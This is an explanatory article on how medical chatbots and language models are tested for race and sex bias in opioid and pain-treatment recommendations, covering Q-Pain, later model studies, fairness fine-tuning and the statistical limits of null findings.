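# Gender and race bias in medical chatbots' pain-medication recommendations, and how it is tested

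## Unequal pain treatment and how a chatbot is tested for it

A medical chatbot is a program that answers health questions in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and answers by producing likely next words. Since 2021 researchers have tested whether language models recommend different pain treatment for patients who differ only in race or sex. The results conflict. Some experiments found that models recommended less treatment for Black patients or for women, one found both more opioid recommendations for certain groups and more suspicion of them, and others found no difference.

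Concern about bias in chatbots' pain recommendations comes from medicine's long record of treating pain unequally. No blood test or scan measures pain, so clinicians have to judge it from what patients report and how they behave, and a patient's identity can influence that judgment. The drugs in question are mostly opioids, strong painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone that carry a risk of addiction and overdose.

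### Race and painkillers

Much of the evidence comes from US emergency departments. Mark Pletcher of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and colleagues studied more than 150,000 visits for pain between 1993 and 2005. UCSF's *Blacks, Hispanics less likely to get strong pain drugs in emergency rooms* (2008) reports that 31% of White patients received an opioid, compared with 28% of Asian, 24% of Hispanic and 23% of Black patients. Non-White patients received drugs such as ibuprofen more often than White patients (36% compared with 26%). The gap in opioid treatment was widest for severe pain, for which 52% of White patients and 39% of Black patients received an opioid.

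Later data look much the same. In *White patients are more likely than Black patients to be given opioid medication*, Thompson and Stathi report on more than 200,000 emergency visits from 1999 to 2020. White patients were 26% more likely than Black patients to receive an opioid, and the difference remained after adjusting for insurance, age and region. The racial gap barely changed over those two decades, even as opioid prescribing rose and then fell.

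Lee, Le Saux and colleagues (2019), in *Racial and ethnic disparities in the management of acute pain*, pooled emergency studies from 1990 to 2018 and found an odds ratio of 0.60 for Black patients receiving any painkiller, compared with White patients (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.83). An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another, and 1 means no difference. Logé, Dadey and colleagues (2021), in *Q-Pain*, an early test of language models on pain decisions, cite this meta-analysis as showing that Black patients were almost 40% less likely to get a painkiller, and the meta-analysis uses similar wording. This overstates the gap, because the 40% reduction is in the odds rather than the probability. If 74 of every 100 White patients receive a painkiller, their odds are 74 to 26, or about 2.85. Multiplying by 0.60 gives odds of 1.71, or about 63 patients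 in 100. Black patients would then be about 15% less likely to be treated, which is still a serious gap.

For opioids alone, Lee and colleagues' estimate was 0.66, with an interval that extends just past 1. *Racial Disparities in Opioid Prescribing in the United States*, a newer meta-analysis by Hirani, Benkli and colleagues that covers more kinds of care, found a significant difference for opioids, with an odds ratio of 0.83 (0.73 to 0.94), but none for painkillers in general. Among the 15 groups of patients behind the opioid figure, seven showed Black patients receiving opioids less often, one showed the reverse and seven showed no significant difference. It is therefore fairly certain that Black patients receive opioids less often, but the size of the gap remains uncertain.

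Findings are mixed on whether the racial gap in pain treatment is wider, as one would expect, when the doctor has less physical evidence of the cause. According to UCSF's *Race Plays Role in Emergency Department Opioid Prescribing* (2016), Black patients with back or abdominal pain were roughly half as likely as White patients to get an opioid. In national data from 1997 to 1999, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Department Analgesic Prescription* found a Black–White opioid gap for migraine and back pain but none for broken long bones, which show on an X-ray. But when Lee and colleagues pooled the studies, they found a clear gap in painkiller use for fractures and other injuries, although five separate fracture studies had found no gap.

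Prescribing gaps also depend on the care setting. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Prescribing of Pain Medication*, Thompson, Stathi and colleagues (2024) found that Black and White patients in US primary care received opioid prescriptions at similar rates from 1999 to 2019 (15.6% and 14.5% of pain visits). The rate was much lower for Asian, Pacific Islander and Native American patients as a combined group (9.7%).

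### Sex and painkillers

The evidence on sex is less uniform. The most quoted figures come from Chen and colleagues (2008), who followed emergency patients with similar pain scores. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), the women were less likely than the men to receive any painkiller (60% versus 67%) or an opioid (45% versus 56%), and they waited longer.

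A much larger study, *Sex bias in pain management decisions* (Guzikevits, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues, 2024), found a similar result in 21,851 discharge notes from emergency departments in Israel and the United States. Both male and female doctors prescribed painkillers less often to women than to men, after adjustment for reported pain and many other variables. Nurses were also 10% less likely to record a woman's pain score than a man's. In a separate experiment, 109 nurses judged written cases and rated the pain as less intense when the patient was a woman. The experiment is valuable because hospital records cannot rule out unrecorded differences between the men and women.

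Other studies also mostly point to less treatment for women, but the results depend a good deal on the drug, the setting and the statistical adjustment. In one large teaching hospital, *Sex Disparities in Opioid Prescription and Administration on a Hospital Medicine Service* found that women received more opioids than men in the raw data but fewer after adjustment, because the women reported more pain and more often had conditions that call for opioids. There was no difference at discharge. In *Unequal Relief*, a study of cardiac chest pain, men had higher odds of receiving morphine but not fentanyl, another opioid, which suggests that doctors may have given women a different drug rather than leaving them untreated. Among patients of helicopter rescue crews, *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* found that women received fewer and weaker painkillers than men but had a similar reduction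 in pain.

### What medical trainees believed

Records show a gap but not its cause. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, by Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), is the best-known attempt to find a cause. They asked 222 White medical students and residents to rate 11 false statements about biological differences between Black and White people, for example that Black people's skin is thicker or their blood coagulates more quickly. About half rated at least one as possibly, probably or definitely true. First- and second-year students were the most likely to accept the one about skin, at around 40%, compared with 25% of residents.

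Each trainee also read two short medical cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone, one with a Black patient and the other with a White patient. Each case stated the patient's race and also signaled it with a name, such as Darnell or Connor. The trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and wrote down what they would prescribe. The researchers judged these prescriptions against the answers of ten experienced physicians, most of whom chose an opioid for both cases.

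Trainees who held more of the false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's, and their prescriptions were 15 percentage points less accurate for the Black patient. Those with few false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and treated both patients equally well. Across the whole sample, race had no reliable effect of its own. Trainees in general did not under-treat the Black patient, although people often retell the study that way.

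The link is also a correlation, and it may not hold for everyone. *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment* (Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up on the non-White trainees from the same survey, found that they accepted the false statements about as often as the White trainees, but that these beliefs did not predict their ratings or prescriptions. With 111 people the test was weak, though a direct comparison of the two groups did find a significant difference. People can evidently hold a false belief without acting on it. This distinction also matters for language models, which *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) later tested on both false beliefs and pain assessment.

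### Why a model might inherit the gap

A language model learns which words tend to follow which. GPT-3, one of the first models that researchers tested on pain, learned from web pages, books and Wikipedia. If people describe some patients' pain as less severe, or more often as emotional, a model that learns this pattern may repeat it when a prompt mentions such a patient.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians do write this way. Markowitz (2022), in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, used a computer to analyze 1.8 million notes from a large US hospital. Physicians wrote less about the pain of Black and Asian patients than about that of White patients, and more about the emotions of women than of men. Hospital notes are mostly private, so this is better evidence of how physicians write than of what any given model was trained on. Young and Matthews also worry that, while one doctor's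 bias affects only that doctor's patients, a single model could repeat the same bias in every consultation it assists. The bias could then go unnoticed because there would be no variation between doctors to reveal it.

A chatbot trained on this text won't necessarily inherit its bias. The text also includes decades of medical papers that condemn unequal treatment, and companies train their models further after this first stage, partly so that they respond carefully when race or sex comes up. Only testing can show which influence is stronger in a given model.

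### One case, two patients

The test comes from labour economics. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with White-sounding names drew more calls than those with Black-sounding names, and only the name could explain the gap.

Researchers had already run similar tests on doctors using clinical vignettes, which are short written patient cases that end in a question about diagnosis or treatment. Logé and colleagues cite work by Weisse and colleagues, who varied race and sex in vignettes and asked physicians whether to treat and at what dose. With only three vignettes, each physician saw few of the possible patients. People are also hard to test this way because someone who reads the same story twice with a different name will realize what is being tested. A language model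 that starts each conversation afresh doesn't remember earlier versions, so a researcher can give it the same case hundreds of times.

A prompt of this kind might read as follows, with the parts in brackets changing between versions:

> A 45-year-old [White man / Black woman] comes to the emergency department after falling from a ladder. An X-ray shows a broken forearm. [He / She] rates the pain 8 out of 10, and ibuprofen has not helped. [He / She] has no allergies and no history of substance use. Would you give [him / her] intravenous morphine? Answer yes or no. If yes, choose a low or a high dose.

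The two versions form a counterfactual pair, meaning two prompts that are identical except for the patient's stated or implied identity. An identity cue is anything in the prompt that indicates who the patient is. Here the cue is an explicit label and a pronoun, but it could also be a name or a way of writing. The White man is the reference patient, to whom the researcher compares the others. This pair changes both race and sex, so a difference in the answers could come from either. Researchers usually test all the combinations, such as four races and two sexes, to separate the two effects.

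The design isolates the cue's effect on the chatbot's answer to a written case, but it does not test whether such answers predict what happens to real patients.

### How chance enters the answer

A model's answer to the prompt above can vary, because at each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word and then picks one. In an example from Logé and colleagues, GPT-3 was asked whether to give an opioid to a patient with chronic pain. It assigned a probability of 0.747 to "yes" and 0.227 to "no", and the remaining 0.026 went to other words.

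A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of word is. In effect, the software raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At *T* = 1 the probabilities don't change, and GPT-3 would output "yes" about three times in four. At *T* = 0.5 the more likely word becomes even more likely, so GPT-3 would output "yes" about 91% of the time. At *T* = 0 the software always picks the most likely word.

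The choice of temperature affects whether a test can detect bias. Suppose that changing the patient from a White man to a Black woman lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.75 to 0.60. At temperature 0, both patients get the drug, so the test misses the shift. At temperature 1, the shift appears only over many runs, with about 75 approvals in 100 for the man and 60 for the woman. A single run of each would mean very little, because two patients who both have a 0.75 chance of "yes" will get different answers 37.5% of the time by chance. Logé and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the probabilities directly.

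Another remedy is to use the same random seed for both patients. The seed is the starting number from which a computer generates a sequence of random draws, and the same seed should produce the same sequence. Young and Matthews compare each patient with the White man on the same case and seed, so that a different answer is less likely to come from a different draw. The control is imperfect because models sometimes change their answers to an identical prompt even at settings meant to eliminate randomness.

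### What counts as bias

Bias here means a difference in recommended treatment that the clinical facts do not justify. The written facts are the same in both versions of a counterfactual pair, so a consistent difference in recommendations is suspect. It may still be justified, because sex can be clinically relevant. For example, a woman with abdominal pain might be pregnant. A good vignette therefore uses a condition for which the patient's identity does not affect the right treatment, such as a broken bone or kidney stones.

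A model might leave one group's pain untreated, or it might recommend opioids to a group too readily and expose those patients to addiction and overdose. Both happen in human care. Hoffman and colleagues think the racial gap in prescribing probably arises because Black patients get too little medication and White patients get too much. After surgery, the gap can reverse. Among 61,564 patients who went home with an opioid prescription, *Disparities in Postoperative Opioid Prescribing by Race and Ethnicity* found that Black patients received doses 6.4% higher than White patients, while Hispanic and Asian patients received lower ones. But 72.8% of the patients had prescriptions above the guidelines, so the larger dose was often the worse one. When doctors kept within the guidelines, the differences between White patients and Black or Hispanic patients disappeared.

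Comparing how often each group gets opioids therefore cannot show by itself which group a model treats badly. The researcher also needs a standard for the right answer. Hoffman and colleagues relied on their ten physicians for this standard. Logé and colleagues wrote nearly all their cases so that a doctor should offer the drug, which makes any refusal in those cases a mistake. Such cases cannot show whether a model offers opioids to patients who should not have them.

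## Q-Pain: GPT-2 and GPT-3 decide on opioids for 50 invented patients

In 2021, Logé and colleagues published the first experiment of this kind. They created Q-Pain, a set of invented pain patients, and used it to test GPT-2 and GPT-3, two OpenAI models that are now outdated. Both models continue whatever text they receive, and neither had the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and to respond carefully when race comes up. Young and Matthews therefore take the results to show that a model can learn unequal treatment from text, but not that current models have learned it. Researchers were still using Q-Pain's cases and method in November 2026.

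### The cases

Q-Pain has 55 vignettes, eleven for each of five kinds of pain. One kind is pain after surgery, and the other four are acute or chronic pain, either from cancer or from another cause. A clinician with four years of medical experience wrote them. Two other physicians checked a random selection and judged all of those cases credible, coherent and detailed enough for a decision.

One patient is a 62-year-old with lung cancer and sudden back pain. Ibuprofen and acetaminophen have not helped, and a scan shows a fractured vertebra and signs that the cancer has spread. The vignette ends with the question of whether to give intravenous hydromorphone, a strong opioid, and if so, whether the dose should be 0.5 mg or 1 mg.

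In 50 of the 55 cases, the right answer is to give the drug. The other five serve only as examples inside the prompts. Logé and colleagues chose cases that call for the drug because they were looking for unjust refusals. They also found it hard to write cases where the answer should be "no". Since nobody can measure pain objectively, a case where every doctor would withhold opioids is likely to be trivial, such as a scraped knee, or to need complications such as a history of substance abuse, a mood disorder or an allergy.

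But Q-Pain leaves out those complications, which are probably where stereotypes about drug-seeking patients would do the most damage. A model that gave White patients opioids far too freely would also appear to treat them well on these 50 cases.

The dose question was meant to detect milder under-treatment, with the low dose counted as the worse outcome. Differences in dose are hard to interpret, because the clinician designed the cases so that either dose would be acceptable, and Young and Matthews note that the expert's own answer is the low dose in all 50. The dose probabilities varied less than the refusal probabilities, and Logé and colleagues based their main analysis on refusals.

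Each case came in eight versions, one for every combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and two genders, for 400 prompts in total. Each version stated the patient's race, gender and first name, and used matching pronouns. The researchers picked ten names per group from a public dataset of 4,250 first names, choosing common ones that mostly belong to one racial group, such as Latonya, Bradley, Guadalupe and Huy. They shuffled the names across the cases so that a group's result would not depend on a single name. Because the race and gender labels, pronouns and names changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them affected the answer.

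### Reading the probability of "no"

Logé and colleagues ran both models at temperature 0, the setting without randomness. GPT-3 answered "yes" for every patient, so counting its answers would have shown no difference by race or gender. They instead measured the probability it assigned to "no".

The prompt starts with three solved cases of the same kind of pain, followed by the test patient. The patients in the solved cases are called A, B and C and have no stated race or gender. One gets no opioid, one gets the low dose and one gets the high dose, so the examples show the format and every possible answer. At each step of the model's answer, Logé and colleagues retrieved the five most likely tokens (words or pieces of words) with their probabilities. They recorded the probability of "No" where the answer begins and, if the answer was "Yes", also the probabilities of "Low" and "High" where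 the dose appears.

In one version of an acute cancer case, the patient is a White woman named Jill. Asked whether to prescribe an opioid, GPT-3 gave "Yes" a probability of 0.782 and "No" 0.202. For the dose, it gave "High" 0.542 and "Low" 0.426. Jill would get the high dose, but the analysis uses the 0.202 probability of "No". The same case yields seven more such probabilities, one for each of the other combinations of race and gender.

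Reading the model's answer probabilities directly reveals small differences between groups with only one run per prompt. If the true refusal probabilities for two groups were 26.6% and 24.8%, a researcher who could only count answers sampled at temperature 1 would need roughly 9,200 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A value of 0.202 for "No" is the probability that the model would continue the text with that word, not a one-in-five chance that the drug is wrong for Jill. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that models' word probabilities don't reliably match the true odds even when the prompt gives the numbers needed to work them out, such as 98 red items and 99 blue ones.

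### What GPT-3 and GPT-2 did

GPT-3's probability of refusing the opioid averaged 25.6%. The averages for the eight groups were close together:

| Patient's race | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 25.5% | 26.2% |
| Black | 25.4% | 26.6% |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | 26.4% |
| White | 24.8% | 25.3% |

Black women had the highest refusal probability and White men the lowest. Logé and colleagues compared every pair of groups, matching the answers case by case, to test which differences were unlikely to be due to chance.

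Eight groups make 28 pairs, and testing that many makes false alarms likely. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Even if a model had no bias, 28 such tests would produce 1.4 significant results on average (28 × 0.05). If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95<sup>28</sup>, or about 76%. To reduce this risk, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. Logé and colleagues rounded this to 0.002. The stricter threshold also makes it easier to miss a small but real difference.

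Nineteen of the 28 pairs of groups differed significantly at the ordinary threshold, and 13 still did after the correction. In all 13, Black, Hispanic or Asian women had a higher refusal probability than a group of men or White women. Black women and Hispanic women each had higher refusal probabilities than White women and all four groups of men. After the correction, no two groups of men differed significantly, and White women did not differ significantly from any group of men. The evidence in GPT-3 is therefore of a penalty for women from racial minorities, rather than for Black patients or women in general. Comparing all Black patients with all White patients (26.0% and 25.1%), or all women with all men (26.1% and 25.2%), would have obscured this.

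Significance here means that the difference was consistent across these 50 cases. It doesn't show that race and gender shift the probability more than other small changes of wording would. Logé and colleagues suggest that future work add two versions of each case, one with no stated race or gender and one with an irrelevant description, such as "green" or "short". Without them, it is hard to say whether 1.8 percentage points is a large difference. The names may also have had effects of their own. Both models sometimes called the test patient "Patient C", copying the last example, mostly when the patient had an Asian name.

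The older, smaller GPT-2 produced a different pattern, in which Asian men fared worst. Their refusal probability was between 1.8 and 4.3 percentage points higher than that of Hispanic men, and also clearly higher than that of Black men and White men. Black women fared worse than Hispanic men, but their comparison with White men was inconclusive. Using corrected confidence intervals, seven of the 28 differences between groups were conclusive for GPT-2 and 12 for GPT-3. Logé and colleagues took this to mean that the larger model was not clearly fairer.

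The GPT-2 result is hard to explain as a model simply learning from past medical practice. In the US emergency data from UCSF, Asian patients received opioids more often than Black or Hispanic patients did, so a model that had learned that pattern would not single out Asian men. It's also doubtful that GPT-2's probabilities reflect much medical knowledge, because its explanations were often incomplete or wrong, and some merely repeated parts of the prompt. GPT-3's explanations were well constructed and showed no clear variation by race or gender.

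### Seven percent or 1.8 points

Logé and colleagues report that GPT-3 was 7% more likely to refuse pain relief to Black women than to White men. This is the relative difference between refusal probabilities of 26.6% and 24.8%. The absolute difference is 1.8 percentage points, but a reader who sees only the "7%" could easily take it for a gap of seven points. The relative difference also depends on which outcome is described. If every answer other than "no" counts as treatment, Black women had a 73.4% probability of treatment and White men 75.2%, which makes Black women about 2% less likely to be treated. The largest refusal gap for any one type of pain was in acute cancer pain, at 27.4% against 24.6%, or 11% in relative terms and 2.8 points in absolute terms.

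For scale, the gap in opioid treatment between White and Black patients in UCSF's emergency data was 8 points, though those patients also differed in ways other than race. Within Q-Pain, the type of pain mattered far more than the patient's identity. GPT-3's refusal probability averaged 29.1% for acute non-cancer pain and 22.4% for chronic cancer pain, a difference of 6.7 points.

At temperature 0, the gap had no effect on treatment. The probability of "no" stayed below 50% in every prompt, so GPT-3 would have given all 400 patients the drug.

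The effect of a small shift in probability depends on the temperature at which someone runs the model. At temperature 1, the model picks answers in proportion to their probabilities, so GPT-3 would have refused about 266 of every 1,000 Black women and 248 of every 1,000 White men. At temperature 0, the model gives the most likely answer, so a shift of 1.8 points changes it only if "yes" and "no" are already almost equally likely, and none of the group differences in Q-Pain was nearly large enough to do that. Patients whose treatment doctors themselves disagree about might include more such close cases.

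A shift could also matter if a hospital used the probabilities as scores, for example to decide which patients a nurse should see first, because even a small difference can change a patient's place in the queue. But the average gap in scores between groups is an unreliable guide to the resulting harm, as Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) found in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* They had ten models score job applicants and student essays, then simulated choosing only the top few. The average gap predicted which groups would lose out fairly well for the essays (a correlation of 0.89) but hardly at all for the job applicants (0.13), and some models with almost no average gap still selected the groups unequally. Counting how often a member of one group outranked a member of another worked for both tasks.

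A chatbot's risk scores can differ by gender and race even when its recommendations are nearly the same. In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, ChatGPT recommended an electrocardiogram as the first test about equally often for men and women (64% and 65%) and for African American and other patients (65% for both). But in its risk scores, being male added 3.2% on average and being African American added 1.3%. Testing only the recommendations would have missed these differences. The extra weight for men may be medically reasonable, since men tend to develop heart disease earlier.

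### Eight later models

In April 2024, Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti published the largest early reuse of Q-Pain, *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*. They ran the cases on eight models: five general-purpose models (GPT-4, PaLM-2, Llama 2, Gemma and Mixtral), two with extra medical training (Meditron and Palmyra-Med), and one trained on scientific text (Galactica). They too measured the probability of "no", and they asked only whether to give the drug, not how much.

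An overall test for any difference among the eight patient groups found no significant bias. Pairwise comparisons found scattered differences, most of which involved Hispanic women. Palmyra-Med was more likely to recommend the drug to Hispanic women with chronic cancer pain than to four other groups. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend it to Hispanic women after surgery. Meditron was less likely to recommend it to Hispanic women in three of the five types of pain.

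These differences are weak evidence of bias. Eight models, five types of pain and 28 pairs of groups allow 1,120 comparisons, and Poulain and colleagues used the ordinary 5% threshold for significance. At that threshold, about 56 comparisons would be significant by chance alone. The same group also came out ahead in two models and behind in a third, which counts against a real effect, although each model could be biased in its own way.

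The overall result is not strong evidence of fairness either. Poulain and colleagues' test treats the eight groups as if each had a separate set of cases, so ordinary differences between cases count as noise. Logé and colleagues avoided this by comparing the groups on the same case. GPT-3's refusal probabilities varied by about four points from case to case, and there are only ten cases for each type of pain, so chance would often produce a gap of 1.8 points in an unpaired comparison. Poulain and colleagues could therefore have missed an effect as large as the one in GPT-3.

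Recommendations differed much more between models than between patients of different races or sexes. A doctor should treat all of these patients. For pain after surgery, PaLM-2 withheld the drug from more than 70% of patients and GPT-4 from only 2%. Llama 2 and PaLM-2 recommended it to most patients with chronic cancer pain but refused it to most patients after surgery.

### How the prompt changed the results

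Poulain and colleagues also tried three styles of prompt. The zero-shot prompt contains only the case and the question. The few-shot prompt adds solved examples, like the prompts Logé and colleagues used. The chain-of-thought prompt adds an explanation to each example and an instruction to the model to explain its own answer. On average, chain of thought led to the fewest refusals and the smallest differences between groups, while zero-shot prompts produced some of the largest differences, especially in Meditron. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4's answers on chronic cancer pain, which differed more between groups with chain of thought than without it.

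Poulain and colleagues suggest that explaining its reasoning steers a model away from biased shortcuts. This is doubtful because the answer comes before the explanation in their sample prompt. A model that copied this format would write "yes" or "no" before any reasoning, so the reasoning could not affect the probability that they measured. The solved example in the prompt may have had more influence, since its answer is "Yes", which could by itself make "yes" more likely for the next patient. The groups also have less room to differ as refusals become rare. Gemma's average refusal probability under chain of thought was below 0.2%, so no two groups could have differed much.

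Examples in a prompt can make a model more likely to repeat their answers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a sample question whose answer was "C". When they used the first token's probabilities to determine the model's answer, one version of Llama 2 chose "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% without such an example.

A chatbot's most likely option at the first token may not match the answer it writes, because a model with chat training may open with "Sure" or decline to answer a sensitive question. The two disagreed on 66% of opinion questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% for the largest. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, found that written answers were also more stable when the researchers varied the prompt, and it warns against relying on first-token probabilities alone.

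Chat training can also concentrate a model's probability on one answer, which makes differences between patients harder to measure. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the chat version of Google's Gemma 4 put 99.5% of its probability on a single opening token when it answered math problems, while the version without chat training spread its probability more widely. If a chatbot put that much probability on "yes" for every patient, a shift like GPT-3's could hardly occur. The Q-Pain method suited GPT-3 partly because GPT-3 split its probability more evenly between "yes" and "no".

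### Training models to answer alike

In August 2024 the same team tried to remove the differences, working with four smaller models: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, a small version of Meditron, and OpenBioLLM, a medical version of Llama 3 (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024, *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*). For each Q-Pain case they measured the largest difference in refusal probability between any two groups, and averaged it over the cases. Meditron was the most sensitive to identity. Its differences were significant for chronic non-cancer pain and, with one style of prompt, for acute non-cancer pain too.

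The models were trained on about 1,500 medical questions from a separate collection, not on Q-Pain. Google's Gemini, a stronger model that served as the teacher, first answered each question with no patient identity included. Gemini then rewrote the question to include a randomly chosen race, ethnicity or gender, and the model in training answered the new version twice. Software compared the meaning of both answers with Gemini's original answer and labeled the closer one the winner.

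The last step changes the model's parameters so that winning answers become more likely than losing ones. For each question, the training tries to make this quantity small:

> −log σ(*a* − *b* − *γ*)

*a* and *b* are the average log-probabilities per token that the model assigns to the winning and losing answers, each multiplied by a constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *γ* is the amount by which *a* should exceed *b*. The quantity shrinks as *a* increases relative to *b*. Since the teacher answered without being told who the patient was, the model should learn to ignore that information when it answers.

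After this training, the largest differences on Q-Pain shrank in all four models, and Meditron's were no longer significant. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 improved the most. The method also worked, though slightly less well, when each model was its own teacher, so it doesn't depend entirely on having a fairer model to copy.

Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that the winning answer is the one closer to the teacher's, which is not necessarily the fairer one. Their method also requires access to a model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models such as GPT-4. A smaller gap doesn't guarantee better treatment, because a model that refused every Q-Pain patient would have no gap. To check for side effects, they tested the models on 500 questions about medical research abstracts and found no major loss of accuracy, but answering those questions is a different skill from deciding who needs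 an opioid.

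## GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 hospital cases: no difference found

Researchers from Harvard Medical School and Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital network, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini on 40 hospital cases. The cases came from real patients, unlike Q-Pain's, which are invented. Their paper, *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations* (Young, Enichen and colleagues, 2024), found that neither race nor sex influenced the models' recommendations. The journal *PAIN* published it online in September 2024 and in print in 2025. Its first author, Cameron Young, belongs to a different group from Richard Young, who wrote the 2026 study with Matthews.

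### The cases and the measurements

The cases come from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The collection covers about 382,000 people between 2008 and 2019, according to *A neural network approach to predict opioid misuse among previously hospitalized patients*. Young and colleagues used its clinical notes for patients with abdominal pain, back pain, headache, or pain in the muscles and bones.

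The researchers removed all references to race and sex from each case, then wrote in each combination of two sexes and six racial and ethnic groups: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic, Native American (including Alaska Natives) and Pacific Islander (including Native Hawaiians). This made 12 versions of each case and 480 prompts for each model.

Both models rated the patient's pain and then wrote a full plan for managing it, including treatments other than drugs. Young and colleagues recorded the pain rating, which opioid the model named, its dose, and its order, which seems to mean how early in the plan it came. Writing a plan is closer to what a doctor does than Q-Pain's task of answering yes or no and choosing between two doses. A model can also overtreat patients in these cases, unlike in Q-Pain's, because many headaches and sore backs do not call for an opioid. But a woman's abdominal pain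 can call for different treatment from a man's, so a difference between the sexes in the abdominal pain cases would not necessarily be bias.

### The two models disagreed with each other

Neither race nor sex had a significant effect on any outcome, but the choice of model did. Gemini's odds of recommending a strong opioid were about twice GPT-4's (odds ratio 2.05, 95% confidence interval 1.59 to 2.66). If GPT-4 recommended a strong opioid for 30 of every 100 patients, Gemini would do so for about 47. Gemini also tended to recommend opioids later than GPT-4 (1.41, 1.22 to 1.62). Tramadol was the most common weak opioid (55.4% of cases), and oxycodone was the most common strong one (33.2%).

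Gemini was more likely to recommend strong opioids even though it rated the pain as milder. GPT-4 most often rated pain as "severe" and Gemini as "moderate", according to *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*, a press release from the hospital network Mass General Brigham. Young and colleagues write in their abstract that Gemini was more likely to rate pain as severe, but their odds ratio of 0.57 means the opposite and agrees with the press release. The ratio's confidence interval, 0.54 to 0.60, is also surprisingly narrow. An ordinary comparison of 480 yes-or-no answers with 480 others would give an interval no narrower than about 0.44 to 0.73, so the figure may come from a different kind of calculation.

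A model's pain rating is therefore a poor predictor of the treatment it will recommend, and a bias test needs to measure both. Because the models disagreed, at least one was probably recommending too much or too little pain medication for some patients. Mass General Brigham leaves it to further analysis to determine which model is closer to good clinical practice.

### What "no difference" can rule out

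When a study finds no significant difference between two groups, the true difference may be zero or too small for the study to detect. The two are easy to confuse because researchers report both as "no difference".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model recommends an opioid to 32 of 80 White patients (40%) and 27 of 80 Black patients (34%). The gap of about 6 percentage points is far from significant on an ordinary test. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a rate 21 points lower for Black patients to one 9 points higher. The result is therefore compatible with no gap, and also with one more than twice as wide as the 8 points that UCSF found between White and Black patients in American emergency departments.

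How much a study can rule out depends largely on its size. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study would usually find, where "usually" by convention means 80% of the time. For two separate groups of *n* answers each, with an opioid rate of *p*, it is roughly:

> 2.80 × √(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The square root is the standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts the gap between the groups. An observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall below the threshold half the time. Making the true gap 0.84 standard errors larger raises the chance of a significant result to 80%, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80.

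In Young and colleagues' design, each model gave 80 answers per race (40 cases in two sexes). The opioid rate in this second illustration is an assumed 40%. The formula then gives 2.80 × √(0.48/80), or about 0.22, so the study would usually miss any racial gap below about 22 points. Other comparisons have different limits:

| Comparison within one model | Answers per group | Gap the study would usually detect |
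|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 240 | 13 points or more |
| Two races | 80 | 22 points or more |
| Two combinations of race and sex, such as Black women and White men | 40 | 31 points or more |

The last row matters because GPT-3's penalty in Q-Pain fell on women from racial minorities. Young and colleagues analyzed race and sex separately, which would dilute a penalty of that kind. Pooling both models' answers would lower the limit for race to about 15 points, but opposite biases in the two models would then cancel out.

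With 80 answers per race, a true gap of 8 points would be statistically significant only about one time in five. A gap of 1.8 points, like GPT-3's in Q-Pain, would be almost impossible to detect.

The number of answers also helps explain why Young and colleagues found a difference between the models but none between races. They had 480 answers from each model. If race had shifted the use of strong opioids as much as switching from GPT-4 to Gemini did (from 30% to 47% in the example above), comparing 80 answers for one race with 80 for another would still have missed the difference about 40% of the time.

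In *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, GPT-4 diagnosed all 45 written cases correctly, whether the patient was Black, White, Asian or Hispanic. But the confidence interval for each group extended down to 92.1%, so this result also doesn't rule out GPT-4 missing nearly 8% of diagnoses in one group and none in another.

These limits weaken the null result, but 80 answers per group would almost certainly have revealed a large gap, such as a model recommending opioids to half of White patients and a fifth of Black patients. Young and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against a gap of that size in GPT-4 and Gemini as they were in 2024, but poor evidence against a smaller gap like the one in human care.

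### Comparing answers on the same case

The 22-point figure is calculated as if the two groups of answers were unrelated, but both come from the same 40 cases. The model will probably recommend an opioid for a patient with a kidney stone, whatever their race, and probably won't for a patient with a mild headache. An unpaired comparison, like the one Poulain and colleagues made, counts this variation between cases as noise.

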